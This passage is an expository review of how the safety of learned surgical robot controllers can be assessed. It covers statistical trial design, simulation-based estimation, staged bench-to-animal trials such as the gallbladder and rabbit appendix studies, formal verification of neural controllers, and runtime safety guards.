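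Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor specify only part of a prior. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand but has no view on how the remaining belief is distributed. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the most pessimistic conclusion that any of them leads to.

Suppose the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some very good value $\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues prove that the most pessimistic prior puts all of the belief on just two values. If the trials contain no failures, those values are $\epsilon$ itself and a rate barely above the target $p$. After $n$ trials without failure, the probability that the controller meets the target is then at least

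$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

For the same 0.4% target, with $\epsilon$ set to a tenth of it, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand needs 208 injury-free trials to become 95% sure. One who is 80% sure needs 432, and one who is 50% sure needs 817. The last figure is more than the rule of three requires, although the two kinds of confidence don't mean the same thing.

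*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that under this method, for some priors, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure in the trials. This can happen when the assessor's stated belief that the controller is very good leaves open the possibility that it never fails. The most pessimistic prior then puts all the favourable belief on that possibility, and the first failure rules it out.

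The reduction from 748 trials to 208 depends on whether the 90% prior belief is justified. Littlewood and Strigini considered how a developer's record could support such a belief. If $n$ earlier products from the same process all met their goal, and there is no other evidence, the probability that the next one will is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. To reach 90%, a developer would need eight similar controllers that had all proved to be ten times safer than surgeons. Yee and colleagues believe that theirs was the first learned controller to use an electrosurgical tool in a living animal, so surgery has no such record yet. A simple, separately checked safety component is a more promising basis for a strong prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest this basis for self-driving cars.

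The same approach can carry evidence from one setting to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has been through a winter without a failure and now must be shown to be safe in summer. In the paper's example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous can replace about 120 summer scenarios with 1,000 failure-free winter ones, and additional winter driving helps less and less. The car stays the same, and the paper leaves software changes to future work. Surgical teams usually need to go in the harder direction, from specimens to living tissue that bleeds and moves, where the assumption that the new setting is no worse looks wrong.

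An assessor can also require less evidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that on the day of certification, a new type of aircraft needs only enough evidence to cover the first few months of a small fleet, not its whole lifetime. Those months then supply evidence for a larger fleet. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 750 operations without an injury give an 88% chance that the next 100 will also be free of injuries, but only a 50% chance that the next 750 will be.

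### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that combines simulated and real runs. SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses a few reliable measurements to correct many easily obtained predictions.

The team draws $n+N$ situations at random from those the robot will face and runs the controller on all of them in the simulator. It then picks $n$ of them at random and runs those on the real robot as well. If $f_i$ is the simulated score in situation $i$ and $Y_i$ the real one, the estimate of the real success rate is

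$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i .$$

The second term is the average simulated score, and the first corrects it by the average difference between reality and simulation.

In an invented example with 60 real runs and 700 additional simulated ones, the controller succeeds in 42 of the 60 real runs, or 70%. In the simulator, it succeeds in 51 of the same 60 situations, or 85%, but in only 80% of all 760. The correction is 70 − 85 = −15 points, so the estimate is 80 − 15 = 65%. This is lower than the 70% from the real runs alone because those 60 situations were easier than average in the simulator. The simulator's bias cancels out because it affects both simulated rates equally.

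How much this helps depends on how well simulation predicts which situations are hard. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the real and simulated scores of one controller across situations. Even with unlimited simulated runs and the best weighting of them, the method can save at most a fraction $\rho^2$ of the real trials, which is about half for a correlation of 0.7 and only 9% for 0.3. With no correlation, subtracting $f_i$ from $Y_i$ just adds noise.

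Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. The method saved over 25% of the real trials for one controller, where the correlation was 0.72, and over 20% for a second, where it was 0.59. When they left out the hardest of the second controller's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared, because most of the variation the simulator could predict was gone. The correlations of around 0.7 for surgical world models don't show what SureSim would save in surgery, because they were calculated across different controllers, not across different situations for one controller.

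The method is also much less useful for rare failures. A controller's real failure rate can't be higher than its simulated failure rate plus the rate at which it succeeds in the simulator but fails in reality. To show that this second rate is below 0.4%, a team needs about 750 paired runs with no such mismatch, which is as many real trials as before.

### Restarting close to a failure

Rare failures are hard to study even in a simulator. If a controller cuts the wrong duct once in a million simulated operations, a team could run 100,000 of them and see nothing. Multilevel splitting avoids most of this work by restarting the simulator from states that are already close to failure:

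1. Choose a measure of danger, such as the distance from the scissors to the common bile duct, and set a series of thresholds that ends with the cut itself.
2. Start 1,000 runs from ordinary conditions. Whenever a run crosses the first threshold, save the exact state of the simulator.
3. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random variation in the controller and the tissue, and save the states of those that cross the second threshold.
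4. Continue to the last threshold, then multiply together the fractions of runs that got across.

If there are six thresholds and a tenth of the runs cross each one, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. In the ideal case, where the results at each level are independent, the relative error is

$$\sqrt{6\times\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\times 1000}}\approx 0.23 .$$

That takes 6,000 runs, while plain sampling needs about 18 million for the same precision. In practice, the results are somewhat worse than this ideal because many runs descend from the same few saved states. A poor measure of danger can also spoil the result. A controller that has mistaken one duct for the other may look safe until its scissors are in position, so the measure should reflect both how well the controller has identified the anatomy and how close the blades are.

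The precision applies only to the simulator's failure rate. An error of 23% on a rate of one in a million is about 0.00002 percentage points. The suturing simulator of Zbinden and colleagues overstated success by 14 percentage points, an error several hundred thousand times as large. If a simulator does not reproduce failures that occur in 1% of real operations, the real failure rate is 10,000 times the estimate, however many runs the team adds. Splitting is still a good way to find out how a controller could cut the wrong duct.

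### Guarantees from training rollouts

PAC-Bayes bounds (for "probably approximately correct") let a team use the same rollouts to improve a controller and to limit its failure rate. The team starts with a probability distribution $P_0$ over controllers, which it can learn from demonstrations. It then runs controllers in $N$ new environments and shifts the distribution to a better one, $P$. If the controllers drawn from $P$ never fail in those environments, their average failure rate $p$ in other environments of the same kind satisfies, with 95% confidence,

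$$\ln\frac{1}{1-p}\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\!\big(2\sqrt N/0.05\big)}{N}.$$

The KL term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution has moved and penalizes fitting the controller to the test environments. For the 0.4% target, the bound requires about 1,860 environments if the distribution hasn't moved and about 4,460 if the divergence is 10. Testing a finished controller requires only 748 fresh cases. PAC-Bayes is therefore attractive mainly where rollouts take little time and effort, which usually means in a simulator, and then the guarantee covers only the simulator.

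### Comparing controllers and stopping early

Choosing between two controllers takes fewer trials than proving that one is safe, but still more than most teams run. In the rabbit group's simulator, the best design completed the approach in 81% of its 16 runs. A similar design, whose image-processing network stayed frozen during training, completed it in 44%. Even this large difference had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The top design was also chosen from 31, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance.

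An ordinary significance test is unreliable if a team keeps running trials until the difference is clear, because every time the team checks the result, it risks another false positive. Badithela and colleagues point to recent sequential tests for robot controllers, which remain valid whenever the team stops.

Many sequential tests work like a bet. The team runs a new controller and an old one from the same starting positions, and ignores the cases where both succeed or both fail. The stake starts at 1. It is multiplied by 1.5 each time only the new controller succeeds, and by 0.5 each time only the old one does. If the two are equally good, the stake stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. So the team can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and conclude that the new controller is better. Eight wins in a row from the start are enough, since $1.5^8$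 is about 26.

The same bet can test a controller against the surgeons' injury rate. The test can end quickly if the controller is bad, because one that fails in a tenth of its operations will first fail, on average, at about the tenth. But an operation without an injury is only slightly more likely with a perfect controller than with one at the 0.4% target, so each one can multiply the stake by at most 1/0.996. Multiplying the stake by 20 therefore takes at least 748 operations without an injury.

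## Moving in stages from the bench to living tissue

Most physical trials of a surgical controller use expendable material. A fresh specimen can substitute for a restart only to the extent that it behaves like a patient. Teams therefore start with rubber pads, then move to living animals and finally to people, running fewer trials at each stage because the trials become more expensive.

Surgical robots went through these stages long before they had learned controllers. A surgeon from the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) led the first human operations using a miniature robot from the company Virtual Incision. UNMC's *Virtual Incision mini-robots conduct first known human surgery* (2016) lists bench, animal and cadaver testing among the preparations, along with checks of sterilisation, electrical safety and software.

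### What each stage adds

| Stage | What becomes realistic | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Suture pad or artificial organ | The robot, its instruments, its cameras and their delays | Real tissue and natural variation |
| Organ from a dead animal (ex vivo) | Tissue that stretches, slips and tears, and differs between specimens | Blood flow, breathing, the rest of the body |
| Whole cadaver | Entry through the abdominal wall, cramped space, neighbouring organs | Blood flow, breathing, healing |
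| Live animal (in vivo) | Bleeding, breathing, recovery or complications afterwards | Human anatomy and human disease |
| Supervised use in people | Patients, with their inflammation and scarring | What the controller would have done if nobody had stepped in |

Bench trials are good at exposing equipment faults. After their work on pulling thread, Wang and colleagues named depth perception and gripper design as priorities before clinical use, and a team can work on both without tissue. But success on a pad is weak evidence that a controller will work on tissue, as the *SurgVIL* controller's failure on pig organs showed.

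A cut artery in a dead organ doesn't bleed, so a controller that clips the artery loosely may score the same as one that clips it well, unless someone inspects or pressure-tests the clip afterwards. In a live animal, a loose clip is more likely to be noticed because blood can leak past it.

The stage names are also rather loose. Yee and colleagues recorded their first demonstrations on rabbit cadavers, but they had opened each cadaver and placed the appendix inside a training box. The instruments went in through the box, not through an abdominal wall, so this was closer to ex vivo work than the word "cadaver" suggests.

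In supervised use on people, the surgeon can take over to protect the patient, but each takeover loses some evidence about what the controller would have done. If the surgeon takes over just before a cut, the team can't tell whether the controller would have cut the wrong duct. The team can recover some of this information by recording every takeover and the movement the controller was about to make.

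### Eight gallbladders

The controller in *SRT-H* has two levels. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a planner processes the five most recent endoscope images every three seconds. It outputs the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and determines whether the robot needs a correction. If so, it selects one of 18 kinds, such as moving the right arm to the right. A second network takes the step or correction, the endoscope image, and images from cameras on the instruments, and produces about two seconds of movement. The planner's instructions are in ordinary language, so a person can also override them by speaking.

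The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time, correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, and chose the right correction 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, 97% accuracy means about one wrong instruction every 100 seconds. Most of these do no harm because the planner decides again three seconds later, but scissors can close before then.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, recorded 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries on gallbladders from 34 pigs. To get that many from so few specimens, the assistants used clips that didn't latch and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. Only the last take of each step used a real clip or made a real cut. With two tubes per gallbladder, there were roughly 68 real cuts in more than 18,000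 demonstrations. For the other cutting takes, the team edited the recorded movement so that the scissors appeared to close.

The preparation of the specimens matters even more. Before recording, people dissected each gallbladder by hand until they reached the critical view of safety. They also rejected about 10% of the specimens for unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. In the steps, the "left tube" is typically the cystic duct and the "right tube" is typically the artery.

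In these recordings, a person had already cleared away the tissue that can lead a surgeon to mistake one duct for another, and had excluded specimens in which left and right might be misleading. If the team prepared the eight test specimens the same way, the eight successes are evidence that the controller can clip and cut the tubes it is shown, but little evidence that it can find the right ones in an undissected patient.

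Within those limits the result is impressive. The controller completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training, and paused only for people to load clips and change instruments, which a nurse would normally do. The developers argue that since robots will always make some mistakes, it is better to build in recovery from small ones than to try to eliminate them all. This approach is sound for grasping but not for the cut, which cannot be undone.

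The test left out bleeding and breathing. The team poured red dye over one specimen and the controller still worked, so a change of colour alone doesn't stop it. Unlike dye, though, blood can well up from a torn vessel and cover the duct. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* notes that the test also left out fogged lenses, and that the cameras mounted on the instruments are too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery. Using smaller cameras, or none, would change the controller's visual input, so the team would have to test it again.

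### Thirty-one designs and one cadaver

The rabbit study reached a later stage than *SRT-H* did, and it is the best available example of how a team moves from one stage to the next. Yee and colleagues recorded surgeons operating by hand with ordinary keyhole instruments. A small device on the shaft of each instrument measured its tilt, rotation, depth and jaw opening, so no robot took part in the demonstrations. The team chose a design using 533 cadaver recordings, which came from two specimens on a single day.

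In the simulated comparison, the team ranked the 31 designs by how often they lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed the jaws on tissue, all without a safety violation. Counting violations alone would have favoured idle controllers, since they never push an instrument out of place. One general-purpose medical model had violations in only 12% of its runs but never completed the approach.

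Five of the designs differed only in how many blocks of a pretrained image-processing network could change during training, from none to four.

| Blocks open to change | Offline error | Runs with a violation | Full approach without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Offline error falls with each row, while violations rise from 1 run in 16 to 11 in 16. A team that chose by offline error would have picked the most dangerous of the five versions. One possible reason is that the more flexible versions learned details specific to the two specimens, which helped only on held-out recordings of the same specimens.

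This trend holds for these five designs but not for all 31. Another design had an error of just 0.138 and the same violation rate as the winner, but lifted the appendix in only 19% of runs, against 81% for the winner. It differed from the winner only in a timing fault in its training data. The recording device reported an instrument's depth about a third of a second later than its tilt, and the team deliberately left this delay uncorrected for this design. The held-out recordings presumably contained the same delay, so the fault couldn't be detected from the offline error.

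The winner had one block that could be changed. It ran on the cadaver for about 18 minutes in total without a violation, but those sessions exposed a serious fault in another part of the system.

The controller's input covers only the last 0.2 seconds, which is too short to show how far the operation has progressed. A separate network, the phase predictor, uses the endoscope video to identify the current phase and passes it to the controller. There are four phases: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, and cutting. They always come in that order, so the team allowed the predictor to move forwards but never back. On the cadaver rig, the images differed so much from its training video that it typically reached the cutting phase within about 10 seconds and then stayed there. In a live animal, the predictor could have signalled the cutting phase before the grasper had hold of the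 appendix.

The team responded by having a surgeon set the phase with a key press, which was the right decision. During the live operations, which used a different endoscope, the predictor agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about the same as choosing among the four phases at random. Replacing a hospital's endoscopes could cause the same failure in a system that had worked well the week before.

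The surgeon now decided when the robot should start cutting, so the live trials tested how well the controller moved the robot, but not whether it could identify the right moment to start.

### Four rabbits

To retrain the winning design, the team made 1,003 recordings from four other live rabbits. They kept 849 and discarded the rest, mostly because the sensor data was faulty or the recording showed something other than the operation. Nearly all the recorded cuts were rehearsals with the current off.

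A rehearsal can teach the controller where to put the jaws and when to press the pedal, but not when to let go, because the tissue doesn't smoke, shrink or part. Only the single real cut in each animal could teach that. Real cuts are about as rare in the gallbladder data, and in both studies fewer than one demonstration in 200 contains one.

The team also tested whether the cadaver recordings helped in training controllers for living tissue. They trained six versions, starting either from scratch or from the cadaver-trained controller, on a quarter, half or all of the live recordings. Starting from the cadaver-trained controller reduced offline error noticeably with a quarter of the recordings but hardly at all with the full set. Yee and colleagues conclude that controllers for live tissue need demonstrations on live tissue. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because offline error had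 predicted performance badly in their own simulator.

All six versions passed the checks on jaw closing and electrosurgery that the team had fixed in advance. Even the weakest, trained from scratch on a quarter of the data, passed with an error about 20% higher than that of the version trained from scratch on all the data. This suggests the checks were fairly easy to pass. They could catch a controller that fired the current at the wrong time, but they couldn't distinguish a good controller from a mediocre one.

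In each operation, the surgeon positioned the instruments, compared the starting position with those in the demonstrations, handed over control and pressed a key for each phase. The surgeon could take over at any moment.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix removed under the controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the controller | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | – |
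| Time with the current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | – |
| Starting measurements within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
| Largest deviation at the trocar | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | – |

The controller operated on living tissue for about 66 seconds in total. In two of the three completed operations, it started from a position partly outside the range of its demonstrations and still succeeded, which is mildly encouraging. The joint-limit guard stopped the fourth operation because the left arm was in an awkward configuration when the surgeon handed over control.

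While the controller was steering, the deviation at the trocar stayed well below the 5 mm at which the system would have stopped. Every reading above 5 mm on the day of the operations occurred while a person was steering the arms. This comparison somewhat favors the controller, since people presumably also made the larger movements that brought the instruments into place.

Yee and colleagues also report that the cutting jaws were closed in all 108 readings taken while the controller had the current on. The system blocks the current unless the jaws are closed, so this is evidence that the guard worked. It doesn't show that the controller would have behaved as well without it.

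The rabbits stayed healthy for a week after the operations, which no earlier stage could have shown because a cadaver can't develop an infection or a leak. How long to monitor the animals depends on which harm is being checked for. A week may be enough for many leaks to appear, but a damaged bile duct can narrow slowly and take months to cause symptoms, so a live trial of gallbladder removal would need a much longer follow-up.

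### Deciding beforehand when to give up

A live trial also needs rules for abandoning the robot, written before anyone has an interest in finishing. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. A surgeon at a console steered a humanoid robot that held keyhole instruments made for human hands, and removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. The robot had no learned controller, but the trial involved many of the conditions that one would face.

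The team agreed to convert to ordinary surgery in any of three circumstances:

- The animal's blood pressure or circulation became unstable.
- The surgeon could not safely continue because of a poor view or too little room to work.
- The robot's technical limitations prevented safe completion.

The team never had to convert. In the second pig, some bile spilled and the liver bled where the gallbladder had been attached, and the surgeon handled both with suction and electrocautery. Because the criteria for converting were already written, a reader can see that these events did not meet them and that the team did not decide afterwards that a little bleeding was acceptable.

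Two of the three criteria rely on the surgeon's judgement of what is safe. The rabbit team's automatic limits were numerical, restricting how far an instrument's shaft could stray from its port and how far a joint could turn. A computer can check such limits many times a second, but an instrument can stay within them and still cut the wrong tube. A trial of a learned controller therefore needs both kinds of rule. For gallbladder removal, an obvious addition is to stop if the surgeon can't identify both tubes before the first clip.

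The humanoid study also shows why a success count needs a list of the steps it covers. No clip applier that fitted the robot was available, so the surgeons moved one of its arms aside and clipped the cystic duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments. This didn't count as a conversion under the criteria, and the paper describes both operations as completed robotically. Two successes out of two would mislead someone assessing a controller for clipping the duct, because the surgeons did that step without the robot.

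Breathing moved the ports through which the instruments entered, a problem that no bench test had included. The robot's base also drifted slightly. The software smoothed its estimates of the ports' positions, and the team paused when the drift became too large. They had to set up or reposition the robot eight times during the first operation and four times during the second.

On the bench, the same robot had followed straight lines to within 1.3 mm but strayed from an 80 mm circle by about 10 mm. A surgeon watching the screen corrects such errors almost without noticing, and a learned controller would have to correct them too. A successful operation under human control therefore does not prove that the arm is accurate enough for a learned controller.

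### From animals to people

Several other robots have operated on live animals with some independence, though they learned in different ways or not at all. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, an earlier robot, STAR, operated on four live pigs in 2022. It needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) had an AI system hold back tissue, pick up gauze and clip a blood vessel in a live animal. Yee and colleagues write that its controllers learned in a simulator through reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The controllers used no electrosurgery.

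The company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot ran the most ambitious animal trial. On 24 December 2025 its Toumai robot operated on the bile ducts of a 30 kg pig and carried out the key steps by itself, including clamping the duct, according to The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. Al-Ahed News' *بالذكاء الاصطناعي.. روبوت صيني يجري عملية جراحية معقّدة دون تدخل بشري* adds that the AI model had trained on 23,000 videos of operations, and that surgeons supervised throughout and could have intervened. The robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and the rest after adjustments.

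An assessor would want to know whether the other 12% included dividing the duct, which allows no second attempt. One pig is a very small sample, and the company said the trial was not direct evidence of safety or effectiveness in people. In January 2026 its system had no approval for autonomous surgery on people and had not entered human trials.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published account of a controller learned from demonstrations operating on a living person, though a small or unannounced trial could have escaped notice. Robots that use AI in other ways have reached patients. *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, from the European Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgeons (ESCRS), describes a Horizon Surgical robot that has been through a first trial in people. Its AI identifies the tissues of the eye and helps guide the arms while a surgeon operates. This is very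 different from a controller that has learned the movements of an operation by copying experts and performs them itself.

A team could gather some evidence from human patients before a robot operates on one. The recording device from the rabbit study sits on the part of the instrument that stays outside the body, so surgeons could in principle use it during ordinary operations. A controller could also run during those operations, receiving the live images and proposing movements that nobody carries out. Surgeons could then check whether it called for a cut too early, or aimed at the wrong tube, in patients with real inflammation and bleeding. Like a test on recordings, though, this would cover only the situations that a surgeon's movements led to.

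## Proofs about the controller and guards around it

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds in every case that meets the proof's assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. A trial covers only the cases that came up, so several hundred operations without an injury are still consistent with a small failure rate. A proof that the controller never causes such an injury would rule out that failure rate, as long as its assumptions hold for the patient.

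A proof about the controller needs a model of the physical system, a precise property to prove, and a bounded set of starting conditions. The model is a rule that gives the next state (positions, speeds and anything else that matters) for each state and command, with a limit on how far disturbances can push the result. The property might be "the tip of the instrument never crosses this plane". The starting conditions must be bounded because no controller can keep its blades off a duct that they are already touching.

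### Enclosing every possible movement

Consider an instrument that moves along a line, with its tip $x$ millimetres from a forbidden boundary, such as a plane just in front of the common bile duct. Ten times a second, a simple controller moves the tip a fifth of the way towards a stopping point 2 mm short of the boundary. Disturbances shift the tip by up to 0.1 mm either way:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-0.2\,(x_k-2)+w_k,\qquad |w_k|\le 0.1 .$$

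The tip starts somewhere between 8 and 10 mm away. Reachability analysis moves this whole range forward at once and encloses every state the system could enter, whereas a tester would run the controller from only some of the starting points. After one step the tip must be between 6.7 and 8.5 mm away, after two steps between 5.66 and 7.3 mm, and after six between about 3.2 and 4.5 mm. The lower end of the range approaches 1.5 mm but never goes below it, so the tip cannot reach the boundary from any starting point in the range, under any sequence of disturbances within the limit.

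The exact range is easy to compute here because the controller is one line of algebra. For a neural network controller, computing it is generally intractable, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, so verification programs compute a larger range that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. If the larger range stays clear of the boundary, so does the real instrument. If it touches the boundary, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that can't occur.

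Ranges can grow quickly in this way. Suppose a program calculates that the tip is 8 to 10 mm from the boundary and that the controller will move it 1.2 to 1.6 mm, but doesn't track that longer moves go with longer distances. It must then allow for a tip that starts at 8 mm and moves 1.6 mm, which never happens. Repeating this for six steps gives a range from −0.1 to 7.8 mm. The program would report a possible collision, although the real tip can't get within 3 mm of the boundary in that time.

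Much of the research in this field tries to avoid such losses without requiring too much computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two methods. One needs little computation and keeps only a separate range for each coordinate after every step. The other is tighter and tracks how the coordinates depend on the starting state and on earlier disturbances. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that highly precise methods scale poorly, and tries to avoid this problem by also working backwards from the forbidden states to find which earlier states could lead to them.

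### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps, whereas a barrier certificate can cover unlimited time. The certificate consists of a function $h$ of the state that is nonnegative at every permitted start and negative in every forbidden state, and a proof that no trajectory can take $h$ from nonnegative to negative.

For the instrument on a line, the distance itself will do, so $h(x)=x$. If $x$ is at least 0 now, then the next position is

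$$0.8x+0.4+w\;\ge\;0.4-0.1\;=\;0.3,$$

which is also above 0. The same argument applies at every later step, so the tip never crosses the boundary, however long the operation lasts.

An instrument with momentum needs a different function, because it can be on the safe side of the boundary and already moving too fast to stop. If it approaches at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $a$, it needs a stopping distance of $v^2/2a$, and a suitable barrier is

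$$h(x,v)=x-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 50 mm/s, with braking of 400 mm/s², the stopping distance is about 3.1 mm. A tip 3 mm away at that speed has a negative $h$, and the controller can no longer prevent contact.

Finding a suitable function gets much harder as the number of state variables grows. *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* finds one for a robot that follows a beating heart, by working out the control law and the barrier together. The paper also says safety proofs for surgical systems are rare because most formal methods can't handle such complex machines. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) finds that a large share of recent work on learned controllers uses reachability because it scales better, although it is less general.

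### What verification programs can handle

Neural network verification checks whether any input in a given set makes a network produce a forbidden output. A verification program must either find such an input or prove that none exists. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems that seven such programs attempted that year. Some of these problems show that difficulty depends on the property being checked as well as on the size of the network.

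| Network's task | Parameters | What the program has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice is right over whole ranges of five inputs |
| Certifying safety in nine standard control problems | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate holds throughout a bounded space of two to six state variables |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The answer stays the same if every pixel changes by at most one brightness level in 255 |
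| Recognising indoor objects from a robot's camera | 466,000–7.4 million | The answer stays the same if the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as 0.01 mm |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | The answer stays the same after slight changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 colour values |

The property to be proved for the largest network is one of the narrowest, that small changes to one photograph leave the answer unchanged. Such a proof covers only near-copies of that photograph and doesn't show that the answer was right. The control problems require a property to hold everywhere in a space of possible situations, which is closer to what a surgical team wants, but their networks have only a few thousand parameters.

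The competition's time limits make the methods look somewhat weaker than they are. The methods had about two minutes for each collision-avoidance problem, but a team seeking approval for a surgical robot could let them run for weeks. When researchers first published those problems, some proofs took days and a few never finished.

Proofs about a controller in operation, where its outputs affect its later inputs, are limited to small systems. The standard test problems come from another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, and range from a pendulum with two state variables to a quadrotor with twelve. *Closing the Loop* uses problems from the 2025 edition. The problems typically cover seconds of motion, or at most tens of seconds. Gallbladder surgery lasts far longer, although a team could try to prove something about one short step, such as closing the scissors.

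The verification programs also make mistakes. Under the strictest scoring, three of the seven gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One of the three relies on sampling and is not presented as rigorous, but another finished second overall. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that broke a rule on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A manufacturer would therefore have to show that its proof applies to the arithmetic of the robot's chip.

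### The network, the tissue and the right duct

The controller that operated on live rabbits processes images with a network of 85.7 million parameters. That is smaller than the largest network in the competition, so size alone doesn't rule out every kind of proof. But the network is harder to verify because it is a vision transformer, a type of network with more complicated internal operations. The competition's vision transformers are about a thousandth of its size, and their makers had simplified them to make verification easier. The controller is also a diffusion policy that needs eight passes to produce each movement, and a verification program would have to account for all eight passes for every possible starting noise. Still, verification programs have been improving, and a team that wanted easier proofs could choose a smaller controller.

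The tissue is a deeper obstacle, because a closed-loop proof requires a model of how the tissue moves and looks, to predict what the camera will show after each movement. The rabbit group's simulated organs consist of nearly 44,000 tetrahedra, whose corners have thousands of coordinates in total, while the quadrotor has twelve state variables. Even if a computer could handle that many variables, the proof would apply only to the simulated organs. The proof could treat the simulator's error as a disturbance, but that error was typically 11.8 mm when the robot lifted the tissue. With disturbances that large, the enclosure would soon contain every structure near the gallbladder.

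In one problem from the competition, the controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers replaced the camera with a second neural network that draws the view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. The program then has only four inputs to cover. The resulting proof applies only to views the second network can draw, which excludes, for example, a view with an unexpected vehicle in it. The taxiway is an easier setting because it is flat, rigid and painted with lines, whereas nobody has a short list of numbers that describes everything an inflamed abdomen might look like.

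A proof also needs a precise property, and "cuts the right duct" cannot be defined in terms of pixels. The right duct is whichever tube drains the gallbladder, and two tubes can look alike but lead to different places. In a simulator the property is easy to write down, because the program that draws each tube also stores its name. The property becomes precise once someone has an adequate model of anatomy and images. The lack of that model is the main obstacle, and faster verification will not remove it.

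For larger networks, one of the competing programs offers a probabilistic guarantee based on samples, which is closer to counting trials than to a proof.

### Guarding a controller that nobody can prove safe

A team can leave the learned controller unproved and put a runtime guard between it and the robot. The guard is a simple, separately checked component that can block or replace the controller's commands. Proving that the guard works requires a model of the robot arm, which engineers know well, but no facts about the controller's network.

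The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed one such design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

1. A capable but unproved controller normally runs the machine.
2. A simple fallback controller can keep the machine safe from any state within a known region. Reachability analysis or a barrier certificate establishes that region.
3. A switch checks the state many times a second and brings in the fallback before the machine can leave the region.

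The region must be smaller than the set of states that look safe, because the fallback needs time to act. Yee and colleagues measured how their robot arms respond to a command. There is a pure delay of 85 milliseconds, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. Moving steadily at the system's limit of 50 mm/s, an arm like that is about

$$50\times(0.085+0.205)=14.5\ \text{mm}$$

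behind its commands. If the fallback just freezes the command, the arm travels another 14.5 mm before it settles. A guard with that fallback would have to intervene at least 14.5 mm from the common bile duct, which is useless in this operation because the cystic duct joins it. At 5 mm/s the distance falls to about 1.5 mm. A guard for fine work near a duct therefore has to limit speed well before it has to stop anything.

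A control barrier function filter does this smoothly. Instead of switching controllers, it changes each command as little as possible. Take a barrier $h$ that is positive in the safe region. The filter allows a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that command and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, $h$ is zero and may not fall at all. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the learned controller requested.

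Let $h$ be the distance to the boundary and $\alpha$ be 5 per second. When the tip is 2 mm away, the inequality limits its approach speed to 5 × 2 = 10 mm/s. If the learned controller outputs 50 mm/s towards the boundary and 20 mm/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 10 mm/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. After a tenth of a second the tip is 1 mm away and the limit is 5 mm/s. After another tenth it is 0.5 mm away, and it continues to slow down without ever reaching the boundary.

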